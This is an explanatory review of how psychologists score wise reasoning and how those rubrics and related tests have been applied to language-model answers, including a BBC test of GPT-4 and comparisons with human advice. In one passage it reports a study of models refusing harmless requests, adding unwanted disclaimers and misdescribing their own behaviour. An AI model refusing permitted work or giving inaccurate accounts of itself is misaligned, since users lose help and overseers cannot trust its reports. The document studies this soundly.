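# Scoring language-model outputs with human wise-reasoning rubrics

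## What is wise reasoning, and how do psychologists score it?

Wise reasoning means thinking about hard social problems while recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, allowing that things may change and looking for a compromise. Psychologists study it by giving people a conflict that has no agreed right answer, such as a family quarrel over money, and scoring what they say about it. A person called a coder assigns the scores using a rubric, or coding scheme, which lists features of wise reasoning and gives rules for judging how far a text shows each one.

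Since 2023, researchers have applied the same rubrics, and some related tests, to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then adjust them further so that their answers suit users. A coder can mark a model's answer to a prompt (the text a user or researcher gives it) in the same way as an interview transcript, but the scores get their meaning from the research on people that produced the rubrics.

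### Thinking aloud about a conflict

The rubric at the centre of this work comes from *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010), by Igor Grossmann, a psychologist now at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and his colleagues. They picked adults at random from the telephone directory of Washtenaw County, Michigan, and interviewed about 240 of them on conflicts between groups. Roughly 200 returned within a year for a second interview, on conflicts between individuals.

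For the second interview, the team used real letters to "Dear Abby", an American newspaper advice column. Grossmann (2017) reprints one in *Wisdom in Context*. A woman writes that her sister-in-law, Dawn, has ordered a headstone for her own parents, who died six years ago. Dawn chose the design and wrote the epitaph without consulting her two brothers, and now wants each to pay a share. The writer thinks the brothers owe nothing, but she expects years of reproach if they refuse. The group conflicts came from invented news reports about places the participants did not know: a dispute over whether Kyrgyz immigrants in Tajikistan should give up their customs, a struggle for power in Djibouti, and an argument over oil on a Pacific island.

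After each story, the interviewer asked what would happen next and why. For the letters, the interviewer asked two more questions, about the final outcome and what should be done. The participant thought aloud, and the interviewer recorded the answer. None of the questions mentioned humility, compromise or other points of view, so anything the participant said about them was unprompted. The team then transcribed the recordings and removed personal details. Two trained coders read the transcripts without knowing the hypothesis or the speaker's age, sex or social class.

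### The dimensions and the scale

The coders looked for the features below. The sample sentences are invented, and all of them respond to the headstone letter.

| Dimension | What the coder looks for | Would earn credit | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of knowledge | The speaker admits that something relevant is unknown or uncertain | "One letter doesn't tell me whether the brothers had ever agreed on a price." | "The brothers are cheap, and that explains the whole thing." |
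| Possibility of change | The speaker expects people or relations to shift over time | "She's furious now, but in a few years the stone may matter more to them than the bill." | "That family has always fought and always will." |
| Multiple perspectives | The speaker sets out how the conflict looks to more than one party | "Dawn feels she carried the duty alone, and her brothers feel she spent their money without asking." | "Dawn was selfish and should have known better." |
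| Search for compromise | The speaker looks for terms on which each side gives something up | "The brothers could pay what a plain stone would have cost, and Dawn could cover the rest." | "She ordered it, so she pays for it." |
| Resolution of the conflict | The speaker cares about getting the quarrel settled, by whatever route | "Somebody has to ring Dawn and clear this up, even if the brothers end up paying in full." | "They'll stop speaking, and that's that." |

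The original scheme had a sixth dimension, flexibility of prediction, on which speakers scored higher for describing several ways the story could go. Later versions usually merge it with the possibility of change, and Grossmann's 2017 review cuts the list to four by dropping resolution as a separate item.

The coder reads the whole answer to a story and rates each dimension from 1 ("not at all") to 3 ("a great deal"), and the researchers average the ratings over stories and dimensions. An answer that gets 3 for perspectives, 2 for limits of knowledge, 2 for compromise and 1 for each of the other three has a composite of 10 divided by 6, or 1.67. Most people score well below 3, and 1.67 would be ordinary for an educated adult. In the Michigan interviews, people with postgraduate degrees averaged between about 1.6 and 1.7, and the professional academics among them did no better than the others.

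The rubric gives no marks for being right, so a participant's score doesn't depend on whether they correctly guessed how the headstone affair ended or whether their proposed compromise would work. Longer answers also tend to score higher, since they have more room for the features to appear. In the first round of interviews, word count correlated with the composite score at .33. Grossmann and Brienza (2019), in *Wisdom and Social Class*, found the same tendency when they reanalysed the interviews, so they controlled for word count.

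Grossmann tested whether experts would also judge high-scoring answers to be wiser by recruiting 141 wisdom researchers and senior professionals. Each of them read four answers to one story, two from participants who scored well above average and two from participants who scored well below, and ranked them from wisest to least wise without seeing the scores. The experts ranked the high-scoring answers clearly higher on five of the six stories, but saw no difference on the sixth, which was about a quarrel between spouses. This is decent support for the rubric, though many of the judges worked in the same field as its inventor and may have shared his idea of what wisdom sounds like.

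### The Berlin paradigm and self-report scales

Grossmann's scheme had an older rival. From about 1990 the psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues developed the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, which treats wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct and understanding of life. Participants again think aloud, but about problems only a sentence or two long: a friend telephones to say that he wants to kill himself, or a girl of fifteen wants to get married at once. Coders rate each answer on 7-point scales for five criteria:

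- factual knowledge about human nature and the course of life;
- procedural knowledge, meaning strategies for handling such a problem;
- awareness of the different contexts of a life and of how they change with time;
- recognition that values and goals differ between people and between groups;
- acknowledgement of uncertainty, along with ways of managing it.

The last three Berlin criteria overlap heavily with Grossmann's dimensions, but the first two, which measure knowledge, have no counterpart there. A participant who knew the law on under-age marriage and how such marriages tend to turn out would earn credit for that knowledge from a Berlin coder but not from one of Grossmann's. The Berlin score is therefore better at detecting whether someone has anything useful to tell the girl. But it averages knowledge and manner of thinking into one number, so knowledge can make up for closed-mindedness.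 When Grossmann reviews Berlin results, he recalculates the scores using only the last three criteria. He and his colleagues also objected that the scenarios give participants little social detail to reason about.

In a third approach, people describe themselves in questionnaires rather than being scored by coders. Some questionnaires treat wisdom as a lasting character trait, and the best known of these is the sociologist Monika Ardelt's. *Psychological Resources Protect Well-Being During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the three parts of her model: cognitive (understanding life), reflective (seeing past one's own subjectivity) and affective (compassion for others). Neither of the interview rubrics scores compassion.

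Justin Brienza, Grossmann and others presented a different kind of scale, based on a single event, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*. The respondent recalls a recent conflict with a friend or colleague, answers questions to help them remember when and where it happened and who was there, and then rates 21 statements from 1 to 5. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*, which used a Chinese translation of the scale, includes the item "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect". Other items cover other people's perspectives, change, compromise and the viewpoint of an outsider.

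Questionnaires are cheap, and they let researchers study how people handled their own quarrels, which interviews about strangers cannot do. This matters because people tend to reason less wisely about their own troubles than about a friend's, as Grossmann and Kross (2014) showed in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*. However, a questionnaire records what people believe, or would like to believe, about their own thinking. Someone who never doubts their own opinion may not report that accurately. Grossmann and Brienza report that the event-based scale resists flattering answers better than the other main wisdom measures do, but they developed the scale themselves.

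The same study is unusual in using both the questionnaire and the coded interview. Among 2,145 Americans who filled in the scale online, people of higher social class reported less wise reasoning. Among 199 of the Michigan interviewees, those who had never been to college scored almost half a standard deviation above everyone else when they talked about the "Dear Abby" letters. Education made no difference when they discussed conflicts between foreign groups. The two methods therefore agreed in direction on personal relations. But they were used on different people, so the agreement cannot show that a person's answers on the scale would match a coder's reading of their speech.

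### What the scores predict in people

If wise reasoning is worth measuring, people who score high on it ought to differ from others in something besides the way they talk. The best evidence for the coded interviews concerns well-being. *A route to well-being*, a paper from 2013, links *A route to well-being* (2013) wise reasoning in a random sample of Americans

 to greater life satisfaction, less negative emotion, better relationships, less brooding and longer life. Intelligence had no such links. The sample was the Michigan one, with between 144 and 222 people for each measure. The standardised coefficients, which run from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, were .17 for life satisfaction, .25 for the quality of relationships, .26 for freedom from negative emotion and .33 for freedom from brooding. These are modest figures: even the largest corresponds to about a tenth of the differences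 between people. Wise reasoners did not report more positive emotion than others. The link with survival was the shakiest, since over five years it reached conventional significance only after the analysis controlled for health, education, occupation and income.

*Looking Beyond Linear* reports that scores on a different wisdom measure had zero correlation with well-being. That measure, an interview Charlotte Mickler and Ursula Staudinger based on the Berlin model, asks people to reflect on their own strengths and weaknesses as friends. The Michigan result is also only a correlation, and contented people may find it easier to be generous about other people's quarrels.

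For behaviour, the main evidence is a set of experiments on cooperation by Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (2017). Participants played a public goods game in groups of four. Each received 40 cents and chose how much to put into a common pot; the experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally. A player who contributes *c* cents therefore ends up with

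40 − *c* + ½ × (the total of all four contributions).

Players get back only half a cent for each cent they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if all four players give everything, each leaves with 80 cents instead of 40.

In the first experiment, with 634 people, some had to decide within ten seconds, some had to wait at least ten seconds, and the rest had no instruction about time. People with higher wise-reasoning scores gave more only in the group that had to wait. Two further experiments, with 547 and 464 people, encouraged some participants to take an observer's point of view instead of measuring wise reasoning. People who took longer to decide gave less if they kept to their own viewpoint, but not if they took the observer's. The effects across the three experiments were small to moderate, with Cohen's *d* (the difference between groups in standard deviations) ranging from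 .17 to .44.

This result has two limitations. First, the wise-reasoning scores came from a questionnaire about a remembered conflict, so the experiment does not show that a coder's rating of someone's speech predicts how that person will share money. Second, the overall test of whether wise reasoning altered the effect of the time instructions fell just short of significance (*p* = .055), although the narrower comparison the researchers had planned was significant (*p* = .019).

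### The same person on different days

A score from one interview is also a less reliable measure of the person than it seems. Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, had people keep a diary of daily troubles and rate their own reasoning about each one. Jarrett (2016), in *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait*, reported that the participants were 152 adults in Germany who wrote for nine days. The correlation between one day's score and another's was only .20. One person's scores varied from day to day at least as much as average scores varied between people.

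Averaging a person's scores over several days makes them somewhat more stable. When the researchers compared each person's mean for the odd days with their mean for the even days, the correlation rose to .48. A standard formula in psychological testing shows why averaging helps. If single measurements correlate at *r*, the average of *k* of them has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = .20, one day gives a reliability of .20 and nine days give .69, close to the level researchers usually want before they rank individuals. The team recommended at least nine occasions for estimating how wise a person generally is.

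The diary relied on self-report, but interviews gave similar results. Researchers in Austria asked the public to nominate unusually wise people and interviewed the nominees on different days. Aspects of a nominee's wise thinking agreed well within a day (.70), but the agreement fell to .30 across days. In the Michigan interviews, too, a person's score on one story only weakly predicted their score on the next.

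On days when the German participants reasoned more wisely than was usual for them, they were also more forgiving, felt better and took a broader view of what had happened. Their average level over the nine days predicted far less. Wise reasoning therefore seems to be more something people do on some occasions than a fixed trait. Grossmann attributes much of this variation to the situation, especially how far it centres on the self.

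### Why these features go together

The composite score counts both admitting ignorance and proposing a compromise, and the Michigan data only partly support combining them. A single underlying factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the six dimensions, and most pairs of dimensions were positively correlated to some degree. Limits of knowledge was the exception. Its correlation with the possibility of change, and with resolution of the conflict, was .03, or almost zero. The same composite score can therefore hide quite different profiles, and a speaker may score well while showing little humility.

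Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), argue for grouping these features together because of what they do. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has forgotten a name or checking a sum. Much of it helps with tasks that have a right answer. They call the rest perspectival metacognition, meaning the skills of managing and combining several viewpoints on a situation. They list six of these skills. Three concern what one can know: intellectual humility, considering different ways a situation might unfold, and sensitivity to context. The other three concern other people: deferring to those who know better, seeking out other perspectives, and balancing conflicting interests.

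Johnson and colleagues argue that wisdom is needed for problems that can't be solved by calculation, either because the values at stake have no common measure or because nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories and analogies, which often contradict each other, as "look before you leap" contradicts "he who hesitates is lost". In this account, people use perspectival metacognition to gather the facts each rule needs, choose between conflicting rules, and notice when the chosen one is about to produce an absurd result. In one example, an eminent cardiologist consults a junior colleague. She has to see that she does not understand the patient's symptoms, ask someone who knows the history, judge whether his experience fits this case, and then accept his view over her own. Each step depends on the one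 before, and managing only one would help her little.

Johnson and colleagues also point out that rival theories of wisdom, including the Berlin model, agree on roughly these skills. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the theories draw on some of the same earlier work and the theorists have read one another. Johnson and colleagues don't claim that these skills are all there is to wisdom. Most theories add a concern for others and for the common good, which a person can lack while being very good at seeing all sides. Johnson and colleagues judge that current AI systems are weakest at perspectival metacognition.

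## How have language models scored on wise-reasoning rubrics?

Very few people have scored a language model's answers with a wise-reasoning rubric. The one clear case is a small test of two models that Grossmann's group ran in 2024 for a BBC article. Their makers have since replaced both models several times. Between 2023 and late 2026, nobody seems to have published a full study that codes model answers on either Grossmann's scheme or the Berlin one, compares them with human answers, and reports agreement between coders.

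### The BBC test

In *Dear AI*, the science writer David Robson took the idea of testing a chatbot's wisdom from an intelligence test. In 2023 Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT questions from the most widely used adult IQ test, and it scored 155, higher than 99.9 per cent of people. Robson asked Grossmann whether he could measure a chatbot's wise reasoning too. Grossmann wrote prompts based on the "Dear Abby" letters and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three research assistants scored the answers from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, whereas the Michigan scale started at 1.

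In one of the letters, a newly married woman complains that her husband insists that they go to bed at the same time, even when she isn't ready to sleep, and that they keep arguing about it. GPT-4's answer got 2 points each for the possibility of change, the search for compromise and the resolution of the conflict, and 0 each for limits of knowledge and multiple perspectives. Its total was 6 points out of 15, or an average of 1.2 per criterion.

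Robson quotes parts of the answer and gives the scores, but not the coders' reasons. The table below is a reconstruction of those reasons, based on matching the quoted words to the rubric.

| Dimension | Score | Words that could have earned credit | What a higher mark might have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of change | 2 | The couple may "coexist happily", or may face "ongoing conflict" | Some idea of how the marriage could alter with time, for instance with new working hours or a baby |
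| Search for compromise | 2 | "agree on a bedtime that works for both of them" | Terms that cost each of them something: she lies down with him for half an hour, then gets up again |
| Resolution of the conflict | 2 | An open talk, then counselling "if the conversation doesn't resolve the issue" | A first step definite enough to take this week |
| Limits of knowledge | 0 | Nothing clear | "We only have her account of what he said." |
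| Multiple perspectives | 0 | At most, a mention of "each other's needs" | A guess at his reasons: perhaps he sleeps badly until she comes to bed |

GPT-4 wrote of the husband that "his controlling behaviour is not healthy", which probably accounts for much of the score it lost on the last two rows. It had only his wife's complaint as evidence, and it didn't mention that he might describe the evenings differently. The quoted passages present him mainly as someone who "needs to understand" her position.

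A more generous coder could still defend 1 point on each of these dimensions, because the answer says that the outcome depends on both partners and hedges its forecast with "if". Those two points would raise the total by a third, from 6 to 8, so on such a short scale the score depends a good deal on who is coding.

The zeros also don't show that GPT-4 was wrong about the husband. A man who dictates when his wife goes to bed may well be controlling, and a friend who told her so could be helping her. The rubric scores how the adviser reached the verdict, and GPT-4 reached its verdict without considering the husband's side.

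### Better or worse than people?

Robson reports that this pattern was fairly typical of both models across all the letters, and he judges their performance to be about as good as that of humans. Grossmann was more favourable, saying the models seemed to do better than people on a range of dimensions other than intellectual humility. The two verdicts are not quite consistent, because if zeros for perspectives were also typical, the models had a second weakness that Grossmann didn't mention.

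Neither man gives human scores for comparison, but the Michigan interviews allow a rough one. Converting the 0-to-3 scale to the older 1-to-3 scale turns an average of 1.2 into 1 + (2/3 × 1.2), or 1.8. That would put the bedtime answer slightly ahead of the average interviewee with a postgraduate degree. However, the conversion assumes that the new coders' 0 means the same as the old coders' 1, and the comparison ignores the sixth dimension of the original scheme and rests on a single answer. At most, it supports the claim that the answer is about as good as an educated adult's.

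Low humility may not be unique to models either. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, 52 people gave advice on life dilemmas, and raters scored it on three criteria. The averages were about 0.4 for humility, between 0.46 and 0.64 for perspective-taking and about 1.3 for flexibility, which here means adapting the advice to different circumstances. The BBC test used a different scheme, so the figures are not comparable, but the order is much the same. People also did best at seeing that things could go several ways and did poorly at admitting ignorance and at taking other people's viewpoints. Grossmann's impression that the models were worse on humility deserves some weight because he has read many human transcripts, but it is still only an impression.

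Average human performance is also a low standard, so a model could exceed it and still give poor advice. The participants in *Looking Beyond Linear* averaged only 2.33 out of 7 on the Berlin task. They scored lowest, at 1.66, on recognising that values differ between people.

### What the test lacked

Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty" because the article's deadline left no time for the rigour of a scientific paper. Its most serious gap is the lack of a human group that answered the same prompts under the same conditions. The Michigan participants spoke to an interviewer, with the hesitations of speech, while a chatbot produces finished paragraphs. Chatbots are also wordy, so a fair comparison would have to control for length.

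The test was also small. Robson doesn't say how many letters Grossmann used or how many answers each model gave to each letter. A chatbot usually words its answer differently each time, and sometimes gives different advice. With only one answer per letter, nobody can tell whether the answer is typical of the model, and the same limit applies to a person interviewed only once.

Nothing in the article suggests that the assistants were blinded to whether a person or a chatbot had written each text. Coders who expect a machine to be glib may read its texts as glib. Blinding would have been hard anyway, since GPT-4's style is easy to recognise.

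Finally, Robson doesn't report how well the three coders agreed. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising*, a full study of human advice, follows the normal practice of reporting agreement. Two trained students rated transcripts of videotaped advice for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking, with a Cronbach's alpha above .82 on every criterion. Alpha measures how consistently scores rise and fall together, and 1 is perfect consistency. Without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell whether the difference between a 1 and a 2 on the bedtime letter is noise.

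These gaps weaken the comparison with people most. They matter less for the finding that GPT-4 passed judgement on the husband when given only one side, because any reader can check that in its answer.

### Other rubrics for model answers

Researchers have since written rubrics for model output that use the word "wisdom" or credit some of the same features. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) comes closest to the psychological work, borrowing from both the Berlin paradigm and wise-reasoning research. Piran's raters would score a series of recommendations as the facts of a case change, whereas Grossmann's coders score a reflection on a conflict.

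At each stage of a case, raters score the model's recommendation from 0 to 4 on seven criteria. A consideration earns 1 if the model mentions it but doesn't let it affect the decision, 3 if its core shapes the decision, and 4 if the model also adds any further condition the case calls for. In one of Piran's examples, a model earns 3 for recommending that corrected statistics be published because an audit has settled the only known risk. It earns 4 if it adds that any new sign of outsiders reconstructing the underlying data should reopen the review.

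Two more components score how the model handles its recommendation from one stage to the next. The first is whether it revises the recommendation adequately when something relevant has changed. The second is whether it keeps the recommendation when nothing relevant has changed, such as when a user only becomes more insistent, though keeping a bad recommendation earns no credit.

Under Piran's rules, cautious phrases and lists of affected people earn nothing unless they change the decision. Grossmann's rubric is less strict. If GPT-4 had opened with "I have only heard one side" and then condemned the husband in the same words as before, a coder using that rubric would probably have given it a point for humility. Piran also wants the full profile of scores reported, along with the lowest component, because an average can hide a low score, as with the bedtime answer, which averages 1.2 but has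 a lowest score of 0.

The drawback is that someone has to decide beforehand which recommendations are acceptable. Piran assigns this to a panel of six: two subject specialists, two representatives of the people affected, and two ethical or institutional reviewers. The panel can register more than one set of acceptable answers when reasonable assumptions lead to different verdicts. An everyday dispute, such as a quarrel about bedtime, might require many sets.

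Piran has not yet validated the instrument. An exploratory study with an earlier version of the rubric covers 71 evaluation records from clinical cases. It illustrates how averaging hides weak components, but Piran does not present it as evidence that the new scores are sound. It is also unknown whether the scores predict good decisions better than general ability does, and finding out will take many models. In a simplified simulation, a study of eight model families (groups of related models) detected a modest gain in prediction only 51 per cent of the time, and a study of twelve families detected it 74 per cent of the time.

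Other rubrics have less in common with the human research. In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a language model marks answers on seven weighted criteria. "Wisdom depth", worth 15 per cent, covers philosophical understanding, nuance and links to broader human values. Acknowledging uncertainty is a separate criterion, worth 10 per cent. A reply to the newlywed that dwelt on the nature of marriage could score well on wisdom depth without mentioning her husband's reasons.

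*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) has a rubric better suited to advice. Answers earn credit for asking the user to consider how other people see the matter, and for conditional verdicts such as "if you left out X, you need to reconsider". One sentence like that would have improved GPT-4's answer to the newlywed. The rubric also includes a warning to scorers about impressive language unrelated to the user's situation, which is a risk with any criterion called "depth". But only advice that engages with identity, values and long-term responsibility can earn the top mark, so the totals measure something other than wise reasoning.

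The only evidence of how language models would score on the Berlin scheme is anecdotal. Treehole's *ChatGPT Doesn't Have Wisdom. We Do*, an essay on a Hong Kong website, describes giving ChatGPT and GPT-4 a version of the problem about the fifteen-year-old who wants to marry. GPT-4's answer covered the girl's maturity, schooling and money, the values of her family and culture, and her own goals. A Berlin coder would probably have given it some credit for attention to context and to differing values. The essay assigns no scores, and its prompt changed the task by telling the model to imagine being the girl.

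### Why questionnaires are weaker evidence

Giving a model one of the self-report wisdom scales would take much less work than coding its answers, but the results would mean less. The event-based scale has questions about a recent quarrel of the respondent's own, which a chatbot doesn't have. It would have to invent one or describe how people ought to behave, and its training text contains plenty of praise for humility and compromise. A high score would show that it can identify which answers sound wise.

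In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, participants used the same scale to rate how useful each strategy would be to them or to a friend. A model could answer that version without making up a past, but its answers would show only that it can recognise wise strategies on a list, and the newlywed needs an adviser who uses them without being given the list.

Even in people, these questionnaires are doubtful evidence of wisdom. The Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News* points out that wise people may underrate themselves out of humility, while foolish people overrate themselves. Participants in *Looking Beyond Linear* scored well below the midpoint on the Berlin task but above it on both questionnaires. The event-based scale correlates with other wisdom measures at only .19 to .39.

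The best evidence on whether models describe themselves accurately comes from a study of everyday behaviour rather than wisdom. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, suspected that earlier questionnaires had failed because they were written for humans. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave them 30 times to each of 25 models. The answers were highly consistent. Then 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' responses to open-ended prompts. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was .09, close to none. The self-descriptions had much value only for wordiness, where the correlation was .40. If models describe even their own use of disclaimers this badly, there is little reason to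 trust what they report about their humility.

Some work applies wisdom scales to AI without administering them to a model. In *Exploring artificial intelligence as a tool for enhancing wisdom*, Rodriguez and Kannan report no scores, but go through Ardelt's scale and another by Webster and argue for each dimension that AI fits or falls short. For instance, they credit AI with "experience" because it can analyse large datasets.

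*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) reports scores from a questionnaire made up of dilemmas instead of self-descriptions. Across 44 runs with nine model families, "Practical Wisdom" averaged 90.4 out of 100, the highest of the five virtues measured. Llama models averaged 87.4 and GPT models 92.3. Because every family scored so near the top, the test can barely distinguish a wise model from a merely competent one. These figures also don't show that models have improved since GPT-4 got 6 out of 15 on the bedtime letter, because the two tests use different tasks and scoring methods.

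### A fuller test

Johnson and colleagues set out what a proper evaluation would involve, starting with existing tests of machine metacognition. These mostly check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers know how to run them well, but the tasks are narrow and have correct answers, unlike a quarrel between spouses.

They suggest starting from the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people and changing them in several ways. The scenarios would have to be new, because the standard ones are published and appear in training data, so a model may be repeating a discussion it has already seen. This is a concern for the "Dear Abby" letters, which newspapers printed with Abby's replies. Grossmann adapted the letters for the BBC test, which helps if he changed more than names and places.

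The scenarios would also need far more detail than usual, because the wise choice depends on the circumstances. Whether the newlywed should give way might depend on how small the flat is, who gets up at five, and what the couple agreed before the wedding. Without these facts, a model can only offer general advice, and a coder can't tell whether it would have noticed the fact that mattered.

Human raters, such as experts, would score the answers against criteria fixed in advance. Johnson and colleagues would accept other models as raters if their scores converge. One of Contreras's findings suggests that convergence among models would not be enough, because models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. On responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at .53 with model judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings.

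The last change Johnson and colleagues want, which goes beyond anything in the BBC test, is to use dilemmas that an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, might itself face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Suppose the newlyweds have an agent that runs the devices in their home, and the husband tells it to switch off his wife's reading lamp at ten every night. GPT-4 could condemn the husband without having to act, but the agent must decide whether to switch off the lamp, and it too has heard from only one spouse.

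They think raters should judge both the decision and the reasoning that led to it. This is difficult because a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and Grossmann himself told Robson that showing something like wise reasoning is very different from using it. They also accept that no test given in advance can settle whether an AI system is wise. They want such systems introduced slowly because people will find out whether they are wise by living and working with them.

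## How do models do on dilemmas judged by other human standards?

Researchers have tested models on dilemmas far more often without a wise-reasoning rubric than with one. Some researchers compare a model's choices with an answer key. Others ask people whether they prefer a model's advice or a human's, or check the reasons in an answer against a list. Models have done at least as well as people in most of the tests that compare the two. However, each test covers only part of wise reasoning, and few give credit for admitting the limits of one's knowledge.

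### Choosing what experts would choose

A situational judgment test describes an awkward social situation, often at work, and lists several possible responses. Employers have used such tests for decades to select staff. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five free chatbots one of these tests. It has twelve situations with four possible actions each, and the person or chatbot picks the best and the worst. The answer key comes from 109 experts, who rated how effective each action would be. The key isn't public, so the chatbots could not have found it online.

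A choice that matches the key earns a point, and choosing the opposite extreme (such as calling the worst action the best) loses one. Scores can range from −24 to +24, and guessing would average 0. Each chatbot took the test ten times. The human comparison group was 276 pilot applicants.

| Who took the test | Mean score | Difference from the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | Significantly higher |
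| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 | Significantly higher |
| you.com's assistant | 16.8 | Significantly higher |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 | Not significant |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 | – |
| Google Gemini | 13.9 | Not significant |

The applicants were a demanding comparison because they tend to do better on these tests than the general population. But the chatbots had some odd failures that the averages don't show. In one situation, 59 per cent of the applicants picked the best action, but none of the chatbots picked it in any of their ten attempts. Gemini and you.com's assistant sometimes called the same action the best in one run and the worst in another.

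The test touches on conflict resolution, and on compromise when the best action gives something to each side. It doesn't show whether test-takers recognize the limits of their knowledge or consider multiple perspectives, because they don't have to explain their choices. For example, GPT-4 might well have picked the most tactful of four replies to the newlywed in the BBC test without considering her husband's side.

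The chatbots also rated every action from 1 to 10. Claude's ratings correlated with the experts' at .87, and even Gemini's did at .78. But two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still disagree about how good or bad the actions are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues compared moral ratings from GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings correlated highly but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

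In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 51 research ethics cases to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured agreement with experts by calculating how similar each answer was to an expert's in wording and meaning. The models averaged between .41 and .45, where 1 would be a perfect match, and did worst at proposing ways to resolve the dilemma. This is weak evidence about wisdom, since a good solution that the expert hadn't thought of would lower the score.

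In more recent work, models do not outperform experts on every task. *EuroExec* (2026) reports that frontier models fall short of expert judgment on decisions facing European executives. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), models and human experts assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders and decided whether to grant them disability benefits. The experts granted benefits slightly more often. The models scored much higher on a measure of intellectual humility (mean 41.4 versus 29.0), but humility scores were unrelated to how well decisions matched the assessments behind them.

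Researchers have also begun to write situational judgment tests for AI. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), a language model checked the quality of artificially generated test items, and a psychologist and a patrol officer checked a sample of them. Their agreement with the model was substantial on average but no better than chance on some criteria. A model's score on such a test means little if people who know the job disagree about the quality of its questions.

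### What lies behind a practical wisdom score of 90

*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* used an answer key checked by the public instead of experts to arrive at its mean of 90.4 for practical wisdom. The questionnaire has seven dilemmas, such as what to do about a colleague's mistake in a report that managers have already praised. For each dilemma, the model ranks five responses from most to least ethically preferable. The researchers wrote their own ranking of the responses for each virtue, showed it to more than 100 people, and kept it only if at least 95 per cent confirmed it. They acknowledge that people are more likely to agree with a ranking they are shown than to produce the same one themselves.

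To score an answer, they give 5 points to the response in first place, 4 to the second, and so on down to 1. They multiply each response's points in the model's ranking by its points in the key, and add up the five products to get a total, *A*. Identical rankings give 55 and exactly opposite ones give 35, so the score is

100 × (*A* − 35) / 20.

A random ranking would average 50.

The listed responses mostly run from the boldest (A) to the most evasive (E), and the key for practical wisdom ranks the middle ones highest. In five of the seven dilemmas, the key's order is C, B, D, A, E. In the dilemma about the report, the top response is to help correct the mistake and announce it in a way that minimises blame, while reporting it at once comes fourth. Someone who answered C, B, D, A, E every time, without reading the dilemmas, would score 100 on five of them, 80 on one and 90 on the other.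 That averages 95.7, which is higher than the score of any of the nine model families.

The models couldn't have used this trick directly, because the researchers shuffled the responses. But a general preference for moderate options would have much the same effect, and the researchers connect the high scores with a preference for balanced responses. The 90.4 is therefore best read as evidence that models lean towards compromise. It doesn't show whether they reason with humility or perspective-taking, because the prompt told them not to explain their rankings.

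### Which advice readers prefer

Most comparisons of advice let readers apply their own standards. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty letters from ten advice columns, including "Dear Abby", in June 2023. About 400 people each read one letter with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, without knowing which was which. Roughly three-quarters found GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

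GPT-4's answers were also about twice as long as the columnist's, averaging 281 words against 142. The team therefore ran a second survey of about 400 people, in which GPT-4 was told to match the columnist's length. Readers still preferred its answers, and they could not reliably tell which answer came from a computer. Even so, 77 per cent of participants in the first survey and 85 per cent in the second said they would rather have a human answer their own questions.

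Of the qualities these readers judged, balance is the closest to the rubric's multiple perspectives, but an answer can sound balanced without saying much about the other person. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers quote a letter from a dolphin researcher in California. She had fallen in love with a man who had to move to the Rocky Mountains, and thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. GPT-4 sympathised with both of them and suggested looking for a coastal town near mountains, which should earn credit for compromise. The columnist was much ruder, telling her to pull herself together and try six months apart, but unlike GPT-4 also asked why she wouldn't consider her boyfriend's happiness.

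Newspaper columnists also have to entertain, which puts them at a disadvantage when they are judged on empathy. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes The Ethicist for the *New York Times*, is a stronger comparison. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares his replies to twenty dilemmas with GPT-4's. The team collected its first ratings in the autumn of 2023. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, so that readers would judge the advice more than the style. The raters were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online.

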